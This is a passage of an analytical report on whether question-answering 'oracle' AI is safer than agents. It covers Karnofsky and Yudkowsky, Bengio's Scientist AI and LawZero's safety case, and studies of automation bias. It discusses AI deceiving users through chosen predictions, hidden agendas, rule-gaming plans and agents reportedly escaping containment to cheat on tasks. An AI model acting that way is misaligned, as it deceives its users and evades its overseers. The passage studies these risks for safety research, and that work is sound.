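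The critics' two complaints are hard to hold together in their strongest form. People who are too slow and divided to stop rivals with an oracle's help probably could not conquer the world with it either. If one determined user could conquer the world in a week, a determined government could presumably stop its rivals. Karnofsky accepted this consequence, since he thought a team with such an AI might take control of the world's resources and stop other people from developing AI.

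### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky made his case publicly in 2012, and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a planner for the real world would have far too many possible actions to check them all. Even Google Maps does not check every route. He compared the problem to solving a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given series of turns will do, but researchers needed about thirty years to establish that twenty turns are always enough. Any real planner therefore has to take shortcuts, and its answer depends partly on which plans those shortcuts make easy to find. Two honest oracles with the same goal could recommend very different plans, so people do not determine the plan just by setting the goal.

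Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky had made the last step, reporting the plan, sound too easy. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends moving a pawn and you ask why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. They could test the protein, but people trying to stop a rival AI developer may get only one attempt.

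Yudkowsky responded to the obvious remedy, telling the program to prefer plans that people can understand, with an example adapted from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers, with 99.999 percent confidence, that he will soon die whatever he does. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. If the designers instead scored plans only by their results, the program might tell the user something false because believing it would lead to a good result.

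In both of Yudkowsky's examples, the system chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's program chooses only an action and then displays it, so it has no such reason to mislead anyone. But a program that doesn't choose its words for their effect may also fail to make readers understand. Its designers could have it try many explanations and keep the one readers understood best, but they would need a way to tell whether readers had understood an explanation or merely agreed with it.

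Yudkowsky allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the right design, and he did not say that human approval was useless. He wrote that anyone deciding whether to build one should first know, in technical terms, what difference it makes to send the plans through a person. He had thought about this a lot but admitted that he had made little progress on stating it precisely.

Karnofsky later became much more concerned about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once assumed experts had good reasons not to worry about AI's goals, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason. He came to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise. This undermines his earlier trust in the experts, but does not show that his planner would be unsafe.

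### Measuring the human's share of the choice

One way to be more precise about the human's contribution is to measure how much of the choice the human makes. Yudkowsky had suggested a suitable unit in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one somebody achieved, and compare that number with the total number of possible outcomes. If *k* of *N* outcomes are at least as good, the strength of the selection in bits is

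log₂(*N*/*k*)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so this is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits of selection, with each bit halving the number of possibilities.

Suppose an oracle searches 1,048,576 (2²⁰) plans and shows its user the best four. It has contributed log₂(1,048,576/4), or 18 bits, of the selection. The user picks one of the four, which adds log₂(4/1), or 2 bits. By this measure, the oracle has made 90 percent of the choice.

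Choosing carefully among the four plans on the screen gives the user little protection, because the user never sees the other 1,048,572. If all four rely on the same mistaken assumption, the user cannot avoid the mistake by choosing well among them.

People can increase their share of the selection by setting rules in advance. If they understand and forbid certain methods, and only 1,024 of the plans comply, their rules account for 10 bits of the selection. The oracle then narrows the 1,024 plans to four, which adds 8 bits, and the user chooses one of the four, which adds the final 2. People therefore account for 12 bits and the oracle for 8, although the oracle still has to apply their rules correctly.

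However, bits do not measure control. If the user can also reject all four plans, there are five options instead of four, and the user's share rises only from 2 bits to about 2.3, even though refusing may prevent a disaster. If the oracle shows only one plan, the user does not select among plans at all but can still refuse to carry it out. People also chose the goal, which the formula takes as given because it requires a ranking of outcomes.

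The bit counts don't measure responsibility either. A general who picks one of four targets from a list also contributes two bits of the selection, but is fully responsible for ordering the attack. The count also depends on how the list is written. If the oracle includes every plan twice in different words, it searches 2²¹ entries instead of 2²⁰ and its share rises by one bit, although nobody does anything differently. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems.

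### What philosophers say about groups

Philosophers were asking when several people form a single agent long before AI advisers existed. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says an agent must have something like beliefs, something like goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. He thinks companies, courts and states can meet these conditions, and suggests that they are a kind of artificial intelligence made up of people instead of electronics.

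The directors who consult their oracle every week seem to meet all three conditions. The oracle's predictions and the staff's reports provide the beliefs, the directors set the goal, and the employees act. Working together is not enough to form a new agent. List says that when workers strike, or villagers cooperate on a public good, the agents are still the individuals. Similarly, a homeowner who once asks an oracle how to mend a boiler gets help but does not become part of a new agent.

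List thinks we have reason to call a group an agent when we cannot explain its behaviour well otherwise. This suggests that the more faithfully people carry out an oracle's plans, the more they and the oracle behave like one agent whose judgement comes from the machine. If the directors nearly always follow the oracle, an outsider could best predict their next move by asking what an excellent planner with their goal would do, but if they often overrule it, the outsider would have to study the directors and their quarrels.

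The critics are therefore probably right that a human-plus-oracle system can be an agent. But the directors' company was already an agent before it had an oracle, and the same is true of any government that might use one. The oracle makes an existing agent better at choosing how to reach its goals. This could be very dangerous, though in some ways less so than an AI agent. The company cannot copy itself onto computers, and a government can arrest its directors. Employees may also refuse to help if the directors try to seize power.

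The idea of group agency also helps determine who is to blame. List argues that people share responsibility for a group's actions if they knowingly and willingly carry them out, authorise them, or design the organisation. By this standard, the directors, the staff who understand the plan and perhaps the oracle's makers are all responsible for an attack on a rival, no matter how much the oracle contributed to choosing the plan.

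The combined responsibility of the people involved may still fall short of the harm, which philosophers call a "responsibility gap". List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible as well. With an oracle, a gap could arise even without sloppiness, if everyone carefully approved a plan whose harm nobody could have foreseen.

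Holding the whole group responsible may not work if its human members contribute too little. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox argues that a group of people and AI agents is culpable for an action only if it could apply some grasp of right and wrong to that action, which at present requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. An oracle is not an AI agent, but the same problem arises if people approve its plans without understanding them, because they could not have judged whether the plans were wrong. They might still be guilty of approving plans they did not understand.

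In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues treat a person and the AI that extends their thinking as a single hybrid system. They think the AI could strengthen the person's moral agency or weaken it by undermining the person's autonomy. According to *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), even a robot with every ability that moral agency requires would not be autonomous enough to bear responsibility, because of its history. If that is right, the oracle's owners cannot pass any of the blame to the oracle.

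### The pressure to remove the human

In 2011 Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether groups with competing planners would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed, but thought this hardly mattered because the first reckless user would probably have won already. The pressure would matter a great deal, however, if winning took months or years.

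Gwern argues that competition will gradually push people out of the process. An agent can match a tool by only answering questions, and it can also act when acting would help. An agent that has learned when to hold back should therefore do at least as well as a tool. YouTube, for example, switched from recommending videos by predicting what people would watch next to a system that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. An engineer called the change the largest single improvement in two years.

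"Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how the human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the computers did most of the playing, but even people who were not grandmasters helped a lot by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong move increasingly decided games. People now mainly prepare openings for their programs to play.

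Chess is unusually well suited to automation because it has exact rules and a computer can practise millions of games. Nobody can practise stopping a foreign AI project millions of times. Gwern's military example is a closer comparison. The US Air Force has struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and Gwern thinks operational pressure is turning those it has into rubber stamps. He also points out that human error causes most airline accidents, so it is unclear whether pilots still make flying safer. But accident figures cannot settle that question, because they leave out the crashes pilots prevented.

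Karnofsky expected AI to remain a partner to humans because most software already was one. In his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky answered that most software never asks permission. A computer moves data around in its memory without asking its user, and a car corrects a skid without asking its driver. People notice the few programs that consult them and forget the rest. The leading AI systems of 2026 increasingly work as agents, including those that searched for software flaws, so Yudkowsky and Gwern were closer to right.

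Karnofsky was partly right about how cautious people would be. He said that connecting Google Maps to your car so that it could drive was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so plenty of people did find it tempting, but the companies spent years testing them first. Governments may be even more careful about weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop automation in some areas, although he thinks the pressure to automate will remain.

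### Three ways to carry out the plan

Suppose a plan to stop a rival requires 200 decisions, and people need two working days to understand each one. Checking them all would take 400 working days, or about nineteen months. The owners then have three options, none very attractive.

The people carrying out the AI's plans could check all 200 decisions, but this would use most of a two-year lead over the rival, not counting the time needed to act. With a three-month lead, or about 63 working days, they could check only 31 decisions.

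The oracle's owners could instead let software carry out the plan and keep people only for emergencies. This would be fast, but it would create a version of Tallinn's master program, the kind of AI agent the owners chose an oracle to avoid. They might also have tested it less than a developer who had set out to build an agent.

They could instead keep a person at every step but stop requiring that person to understand the decisions. At five minutes each, approving all 200 decisions would take less than 17 hours. This is probably the most tempting option, because it keeps the appearance of human control, and in experiments, professionals have accepted a machine's advice too readily. The person could still refuse something that looked outrageous, but would miss most of what was wrong with a subtle plan.

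The owners can make this choice less stark. Seven teams working at the same time could check 400 days' worth of decisions in 57 working days, just within three months. But they could not work in parallel if each decision depended on the result of the one before, and seven teams are more likely than one to leak the plan. The owners could also study the twenty most dangerous decisions closely and approve the rest quickly, which might work well if they could tell which twenty those were. An honest oracle could help identify them, but the owners would then be relying on it to choose which of its own advice they check closely.

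Ministers already approve many things they do not fully understand. They depend on officials who do, and who can explain their reasoning, disagree with one another and lose their jobs. An oracle's owners could copy part of this by having independent experts examine its plans. This would work only while at least some of the experts could understand the plans.

### Whether narrow machinery avoids the choice

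A fuse cuts off electricity when the current is too strong. It acts faster than any person could, and it has no goals or plans. An oracle might help engineers design a similar device that disables an AI chip if the chip joins a training run above an agreed size. People could understand the rule, test the device on their own chips and approve it once. For that one job, they would get a fast response without using an AI agent or approving something they did not understand.

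But the device would work only where somebody had installed it. The owners would need the rival's consent, the chipmaker's cooperation or some way to force the rival to accept it. The rival would also look for ways around a fixed rule, as Nvidia did when it designed the A800 to fit American export limits. People would have to keep updating the rule, and each time they would face the same choice between checking the update slowly and approving it blindly.

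Some people hope that the planner could be narrow. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Richard Ngo lists tasks from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. He observes that the argument that searching for a successful plan leads to dangerous agents has the same form for every task but is clearly wrong about chess, so someone has to explain where on the list the danger begins. Ngo hopes that the first AI capable of groundbreaking science will be much worse at taking over the world than at science, for the same evolutionary reasons he gave Yudkowsky.

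Another commenter suggests that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, is hard but isolated, so the commenter thinks a safe system could probably do it. Designing a chip device is also fairly isolated, but stopping a rival requires the planner to predict how companies, officials and spies will react. Ngo's hope is therefore much more plausible for an oracle that designs equipment than for one that directs a campaign.

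Tallinn considered almost exactly this case in June 2011. He gave a "nontrivial but significantly below 50%" probability that people equipped with narrow AI could become powerful enough to delay or block the arrival of more general AI. He thought narrow systems would become much more powerful, but that rivals could attack their owners in areas where the systems were weak. He also doubted that predicting a world full of intelligent people was any easier than programming. Karnofsky was more optimistic about what such a team could do, but neither of them worked out how it would stop everyone else.

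Narrow software can also become part of an agent. Gwern calls Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool, a possible "secret agent". Google presumably experiments with the service to increase its use, drivers follow the directions, and their phones report what happened. Together, the company, the software and the drivers try things, observe the results and adjust, although nobody designed the map as an agent. This is partly a guess about how Google works, but it shows that people can build a feedback loop around a tool even when its purpose is limited.

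Gwern notes that the engineer Eric Drexler expects narrow tools to win in the market despite the advantages of agents. If Drexler is right, the owners might assemble a campaign from many separate tools, such as ones for tracking chips, designing inspections and drafting laws. Someone would still have to decide which tool to use next and what to do with its answer. The campaign would move at human speed if people made those decisions, but handing them to a program would amount to building Tallinn's master program from smaller parts.

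## Bengio's Scientist AI and the problem of other developers

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is probably the most detailed design for an AI that answers questions without having goals. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, published it with twelve co-authors in February 2025 and started a nonprofit, LawZero, that June to build it. He and his co-authors discuss both of the critics' complaints, considering how people could turn such a system into an agent and what to do about developers who build agents anyway.

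### A world model and an inference machine

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing all the theories. Suppose that a rival developer has bought a lot of electrical equipment, and the oracle's owners ask how likely it is to start a large training run by June. The world model gives a 50 percent chance that the equipment is for training AI, 30 percent that it is for ordinary cloud services and 20 percent that it is for resale. If the chance of a run by June is 80 percent in the case of training, 10 percent for cloud services and 5 percent for resale, the answer is

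0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.44

or 44 percent. Real questions involve far too many theories to add up like this, so a neural network would approximate the answer, and more computing power should bring it closer to the correct one.

The system would also learn to distinguish "somebody wrote X" from "X is true". If a rival announced that it had stopped work, the system would treat the announcement as evidence to explain and separately estimate whether the rival had really stopped.

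Bengio and colleagues think that removing any one of an agent's intelligence, goals or ability to act would prevent most loss of control, but they restrict both goals and ability to act in case one restriction fails. The Scientist AI can only give probabilities, and its training never rewards it for changing the world. Ordinary chatbots learn partly from rewards for answers that people like, which can teach them to flatter.

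### The safeguards when people act on the answers

Bengio and colleagues admit that an oracle might count as an agent, because it can act indirectly through users who act on its answers. For example, if its training rewarded long-term accuracy, it could score well by giving answers that make the world easier to predict. Their main safeguard is to train the system on a fixed dataset, so that nothing that happens after it answers can affect its score.

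An institution could undo its oracle's disinterest without meaning to. If the owners train five versions and keep the one whose advice works best against a rival, they are selecting for influence on the world, much as rewards would. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's formal safety case, allows developers to add the results of past advice to the data for a later training run, but forbids using them to choose between versions. A company that normally keeps the advisers who get results would have to choose its oracle differently.

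Some predictions come true because somebody makes them. If an oracle predicts that a rival will rush its project, the oracle's owners may prepare to sabotage the project, and the rival may rush because it notices the preparations. Several different predictions can each come true this way. In one example from the safety case, any forecast between 25 and 75 percent makes itself accurate. A system with a hidden preference could therefore choose among these forecasts without being any less accurate.

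The 2025 remedy is a counterfactual query, where the owners ask what would happen if somebody deleted the answer before anyone read it. This works well for forecasting when a rival will finish a model if nobody interferes, but less well for a plan, because the owners want to know what will happen after they read the plan and act. They could instead ask how the rival would respond if a government blocked its chip shipments in March, without mentioning where the idea came from. But once they act, any forecast that assumed they would do nothing is out of date.

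The 2026 version can predict the effects of its own answers. If several answers would each come true once given, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safest. Whoever writes those rules therefore helps decide which future comes about.

A system could also have room to choose if a question had no single correct answer. The probability of *Y* given *X* is

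P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*X*)

If *X* is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any number fits. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system reject questions with contradictory premises, and sometimes those with extremely unlikely ones. This could be a problem for anyone trying to stop every rival, because the boldest plans may start from premises that look nearly impossible, such as all the major governments closing their largest data centres in the same week.

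The Scientist AI would start afresh with each question and keep no memory in which a scheme could develop. But a committee that reported back to it every week would create the feedback loop that Bengio and colleagues warn about, and the committee's files would serve as the memory that the designers left out. Starting afresh would still make a hidden goal harder to pursue, because the network would have to work out its situation again from each question. The designers would also avoid mentioning the AI in the questions, but the system could infer a lot from a report on how its last plan went.

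The design also favours simple theories. Each extra bit that a theory needs halves its probability before the system considers any data, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less likely. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. Bengio and colleagues therefore think hidden agendas are unlikely, though they want more research. These protections have no effect on goals that the owners state openly in their questions.

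Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for an action plan could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even without rewards, because picking the plans most likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward. If a goal is very hard to reach within the safety rules, as stopping every rival without hurting anyone is, the system may also find a plan that follows the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose.

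If the safeguards work, a human-plus-oracle system should at least pursue its owners' goals rather than the machine's. This would be a great improvement on an agent with unknown goals, but it would not make the owners wise or well-meaning. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot prevent misuse, and they also call for laws and treaties.

### Guardrails

A guardrail is a check that can block an AI's output before it has any effect. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. It then estimates a 30 percent chance that telling the user would cause serious harm, compares this with the risk of giving no answer, and withholds the 55 percent figure.

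A guardrail might well refuse to help anyone stop rival developers. One of the safety case's example harms is a system that concentrates too much economic, computing or political power in a single actor, and a successful plan to disable every foreign AI project could do that. An oracle with this guardrail might still help to design inspections or draft a treaty. That restriction seems sensible, but the oracle's owners would set the threshold and could loosen it if they were frightened.

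The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent, and it works best when silence is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs separate analysis when silence is itself risky. If the oracle's owners expect a rival to destroy the world within a year, they would say, perhaps reasonably, that silence is risky in their case.

A series of answers can also be dangerous even if each one looks safe. Suppose a plan requires 200 answers, and each raises the odds of a disaster by 2 percent. If the increases compound, the odds rise about 52-fold, and a risk of one in 1,000 becomes about 5 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole series but leave the details to future work. This would require a record of every answer, and a determined user might spread the questions among several companies.

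The same method could serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of another developer's agent. LawZero plans this use first, because a system that only makes predictions can estimate whether a proposed action would do harm. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compares this to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers from chatbots. He wants the system to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that it can reject an action when its estimate is too uncertain.

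### LawZero's formal safety case

The safety case of July 2026 addresses the danger that training accidentally produces a predictor with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They prove that, under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, when untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

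Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards harmful results, and *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. It would have to approve 10,000 bad replies to severely harm 100 users over 100 risky exchanges each. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because a single mistaken belief about what harms people could cause thousands of them at once.

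The theorem is less reassuring about plans against rivals because a single error could help start a war. For example, the oracle might underestimate the chance that a nuclear-armed state would retaliate for an attack on its data centre. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor. The argument therefore supports trusting the oracle's motives, but not the plans of a government that consults it every week.

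### A superintelligent agent for defence

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. They would rather not ask an untrusted agent, because it might propose code with hidden flaws that serve its own goals.

They argue that humanity may need such an agent to defend itself against a rogue superintelligence. One could appear if hostile people turned a non-agentic AI into an agent, or if a state used an uncontrolled AI to threaten others. Regulations and treaties could make this less likely but not rule it out.

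The proposal to use an agent concedes a good deal to the critics, because people who could reliably defeat a rogue superintelligence with an oracle's advice would not need one. People might well be too slow to do so. The proposal also resembles the use Yudkowsky imagined for a textbook from the future.

But Bengio and colleagues say only that a defensive agent may be necessary to resist a rogue system, not to shut down every laboratory that might build one. They do not concede that somebody must perform a pivotal act. Prevention could still work, and each rival that a treaty restrains is one less source of danger.

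The defence also depends on a demanding timetable, because LawZero or somebody else would have to finish the Scientist AI, use it to solve the safety problem, and build the agent before a rogue system appeared. The Scientist AI might also find that a safe superintelligent agent is impossible, which would leave prevention as the only protection. Even a successful project could provoke the kind of sabotage that MAIM describes.

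### What rival developers would have to accept

| Answer to rival developers | What they would have to accept | If one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on their agents | A check that can block profitable actions, and its cost | Its agents act without the check |
| A safer design for agents | A different training method, perhaps from the beginning | It goes on building agents as before |
| Regulation and treaties | Inspections, limits and penalties | Governments must force it to comply or put up with it |
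| A defensive superintelligence | A very powerful AI under somebody else's control | It may sabotage the project or build its own |

Guardrails require the least of other developers. Companies already monitor their agents and have a selfish reason to do it better. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026 that agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and done things that would be crimes if people did them. A developer might gladly pay for a guardrail that prevented such embarrassments. It would be less willing to use one that often blocked what its customers wanted, and a state building an AI weapon might not want one at all.

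In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that global coordination is the only solution to the race between developers, and hoped it would be easier to achieve if people had a safe way to get many of the benefits of AI. This is perhaps the best reason to think an oracle could help with rivals. A country that can get new medicines from a Scientist AI gives up less by agreeing not to build superintelligent agents. But such benefits do little for a government that mainly wants a military advantage, and somebody still has to check that everyone keeps the agreement.

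LawZero has since moved towards building agents itself. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, so the next step after guardrails is an agentic Scientist AI. Its designers would ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose what to do. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled an old criticism of the plan, that an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent in this way. Bengio now intends to turn the oracle into an agent deliberately while keeping the safety guarantees.

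This is a better answer to rivals than a pure oracle, because it offers them the kind of product they are trying to build. It would also remove many of the delays of relying on people to act. But it gives up the protection of having people carry out every action, and the published safety case leaves the safety of such agents to future work. If LawZero succeeds, the oracle will be useful mainly as a component of another system.

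### Whether a non-agentic system would fall behind

Rivals are unlikely to adopt a safer design that works much less well. A critic argues in the forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, much as Gwern does, that LawZero will always trail laboratories that let their AIs explore. The critic also argues that passive data often cannot show what causes what. For example, people who carry umbrellas may also tend to wear boots without either habit causing the other. The critic adds that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it.

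Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Their system would suggest the experiments that should best distinguish between its theories, and people would run them and add the results to its data, so it could learn from interventions without performing any. A commenter on the post points out that the data would also contain a great deal that people already know about causes. The critic replies that a system confined to human knowledge would be an index and not a scientist, but the critic overlooks the new experiments.

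Relying on people to run experiments would still slow the system down, much more in some fields than in others. A drug trial takes months whoever designs it, so waiting a day for a person's approval hardly matters. But many experiments in AI research are programs, and an agent could run thousands of them while a human team was deciding which to try. A non-agentic system would probably be at its greatest disadvantage in AI research, the work that decides the race between AI developers.

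Bengio expects to reuse most of the methods and data behind today's leading models and says the work will take less than a decade, though the lead over rivals may not last even a few years. The Scientist AI was still under development in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so nobody can yet compare a full-scale version with the leading agents. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists and has since received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia in July. This funding is large for a research group, but far less than the cost of one of the largest AI data centres.

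In September, Bengio called for effective governance as well as a new way of training AI, and for treaties and controls like those on nuclear weapons. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he worried in November that society is not ready for what is coming. His doubts that regulation will come in time are a serious problem for a plan that depends on governments to restrain anyone who rejects the safer design.

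His October appeal to safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies requires neither a treaty nor the companies' consent, since any employee can resign. If enough skilled people left, their employers might slow down, and some of those who left could join projects like LawZero. But the companies might replace them with people who worry less about safety, and the appeal has little effect in countries where researchers cannot easily refuse to work for the state.

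## Experiments on how professionals use AI advice

An honest oracle helps its owners only if they can tell which of its recommendations to follow. If they reject good advice, they lose its benefit, and if they accept everything, they let the oracle decide. Nobody has tested whether people can make this judgment about plans to stop rival AI developers, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people use advice from ordinary AI systems. The participants range from cancer specialists to paid online volunteers, and very few were making real decisions.

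### Whether people add anything to a better adviser

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. Because the tasks varied so much, they used a standard measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

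(average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would score at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). For example, one AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for people and 69 percent for the two together. In identifying birds in photographs, an AI also scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when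 to trust the AI. This is a problem for an oracle's owners, who need it mainly for planning that it does better than they do.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

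The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because the researchers had carefully refined its instructions, while the doctors wrote their own. Some of the gap may therefore come from the doctors' inexperience at questioning an AI, which an oracle's owners could overcome with practice. The comparison also favours GPT-4 because people had already examined the patients and summarised the facts.

In later trials, AI helped doctors more. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in cases with no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 adapted to work with clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research, AI improved doctors' performance in both trials, but doctors with AI still did not clearly beat AI alone.

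The pattern persists with much stronger models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 101 physicians wrote plans for cases that family doctors and other generalists had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they were still worse than those of many AI systems working alone. Some doctors barely used the AI, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case. They left out many of its good suggestions. Adding everything it suggested to the doctors' own plans would have produced better plans than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 did, so each set of plans evidently contained good ideas that the other lacked.

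Whether this justifies accepting all of an AI's advice depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Wu and colleagues found that following an AI's advice directly could cause severe harm in 3 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. A doctor can safely accept all the suggestions of an adviser like that and add to them. But if an oracle's plan against a rival includes an attack that would start a war, the oracle's owners cannot fix the plan by adding to it.

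Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their comparison for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all the reviewing, with only small human checks, and few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Still, the result closely matches the earlier one, and almost none of the studies overlap.

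Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. An oracle's owners might therefore concentrate on the questions they understand best, such as which allies would cooperate, and rely on the oracle for chip engineering.

These experiments mostly measure average performance, but the main reason to have people check an oracle's plans is to prevent a rare disaster. A person who makes the average plan slightly worse could still be well worth having if they stop a plan that would start a war. Whether people would stop such a plan depends on how they respond to wrong advice.

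### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing an AI's suggestion. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell further, from 80 to 20 percent.

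*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a leading language model's mistakes also misled physicians. Explaining the advice may not prevent this. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with a visual explanation.

Deference does less harm when the adviser is nearly always right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. They corrected a mistake of their own in 9.1 percent of cases, while the AI was wrong in 2.3 percent. The pathologists' final diagnosis was right about 91 percent of the time, so they would have done better to accept every diagnosis the AI gave.

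That high accuracy also makes people stop checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If an oracle had been right for years, its users might therefore be at their least careful when it finally made a serious mistake.

People may defer to AI less in ordinary work than they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial in real clinics, where some specialists received a chatbot's report on the patient before the consultation. The researchers could not distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without a report, so there was no sign of copying. But the doctors may just have taken little notice of the reports.

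### Advice in security decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

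People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

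The participants were members of the public doing a task that junior military staff would do. The results are therefore weak evidence of how ministers would judge a long plan if they had months to think about it.

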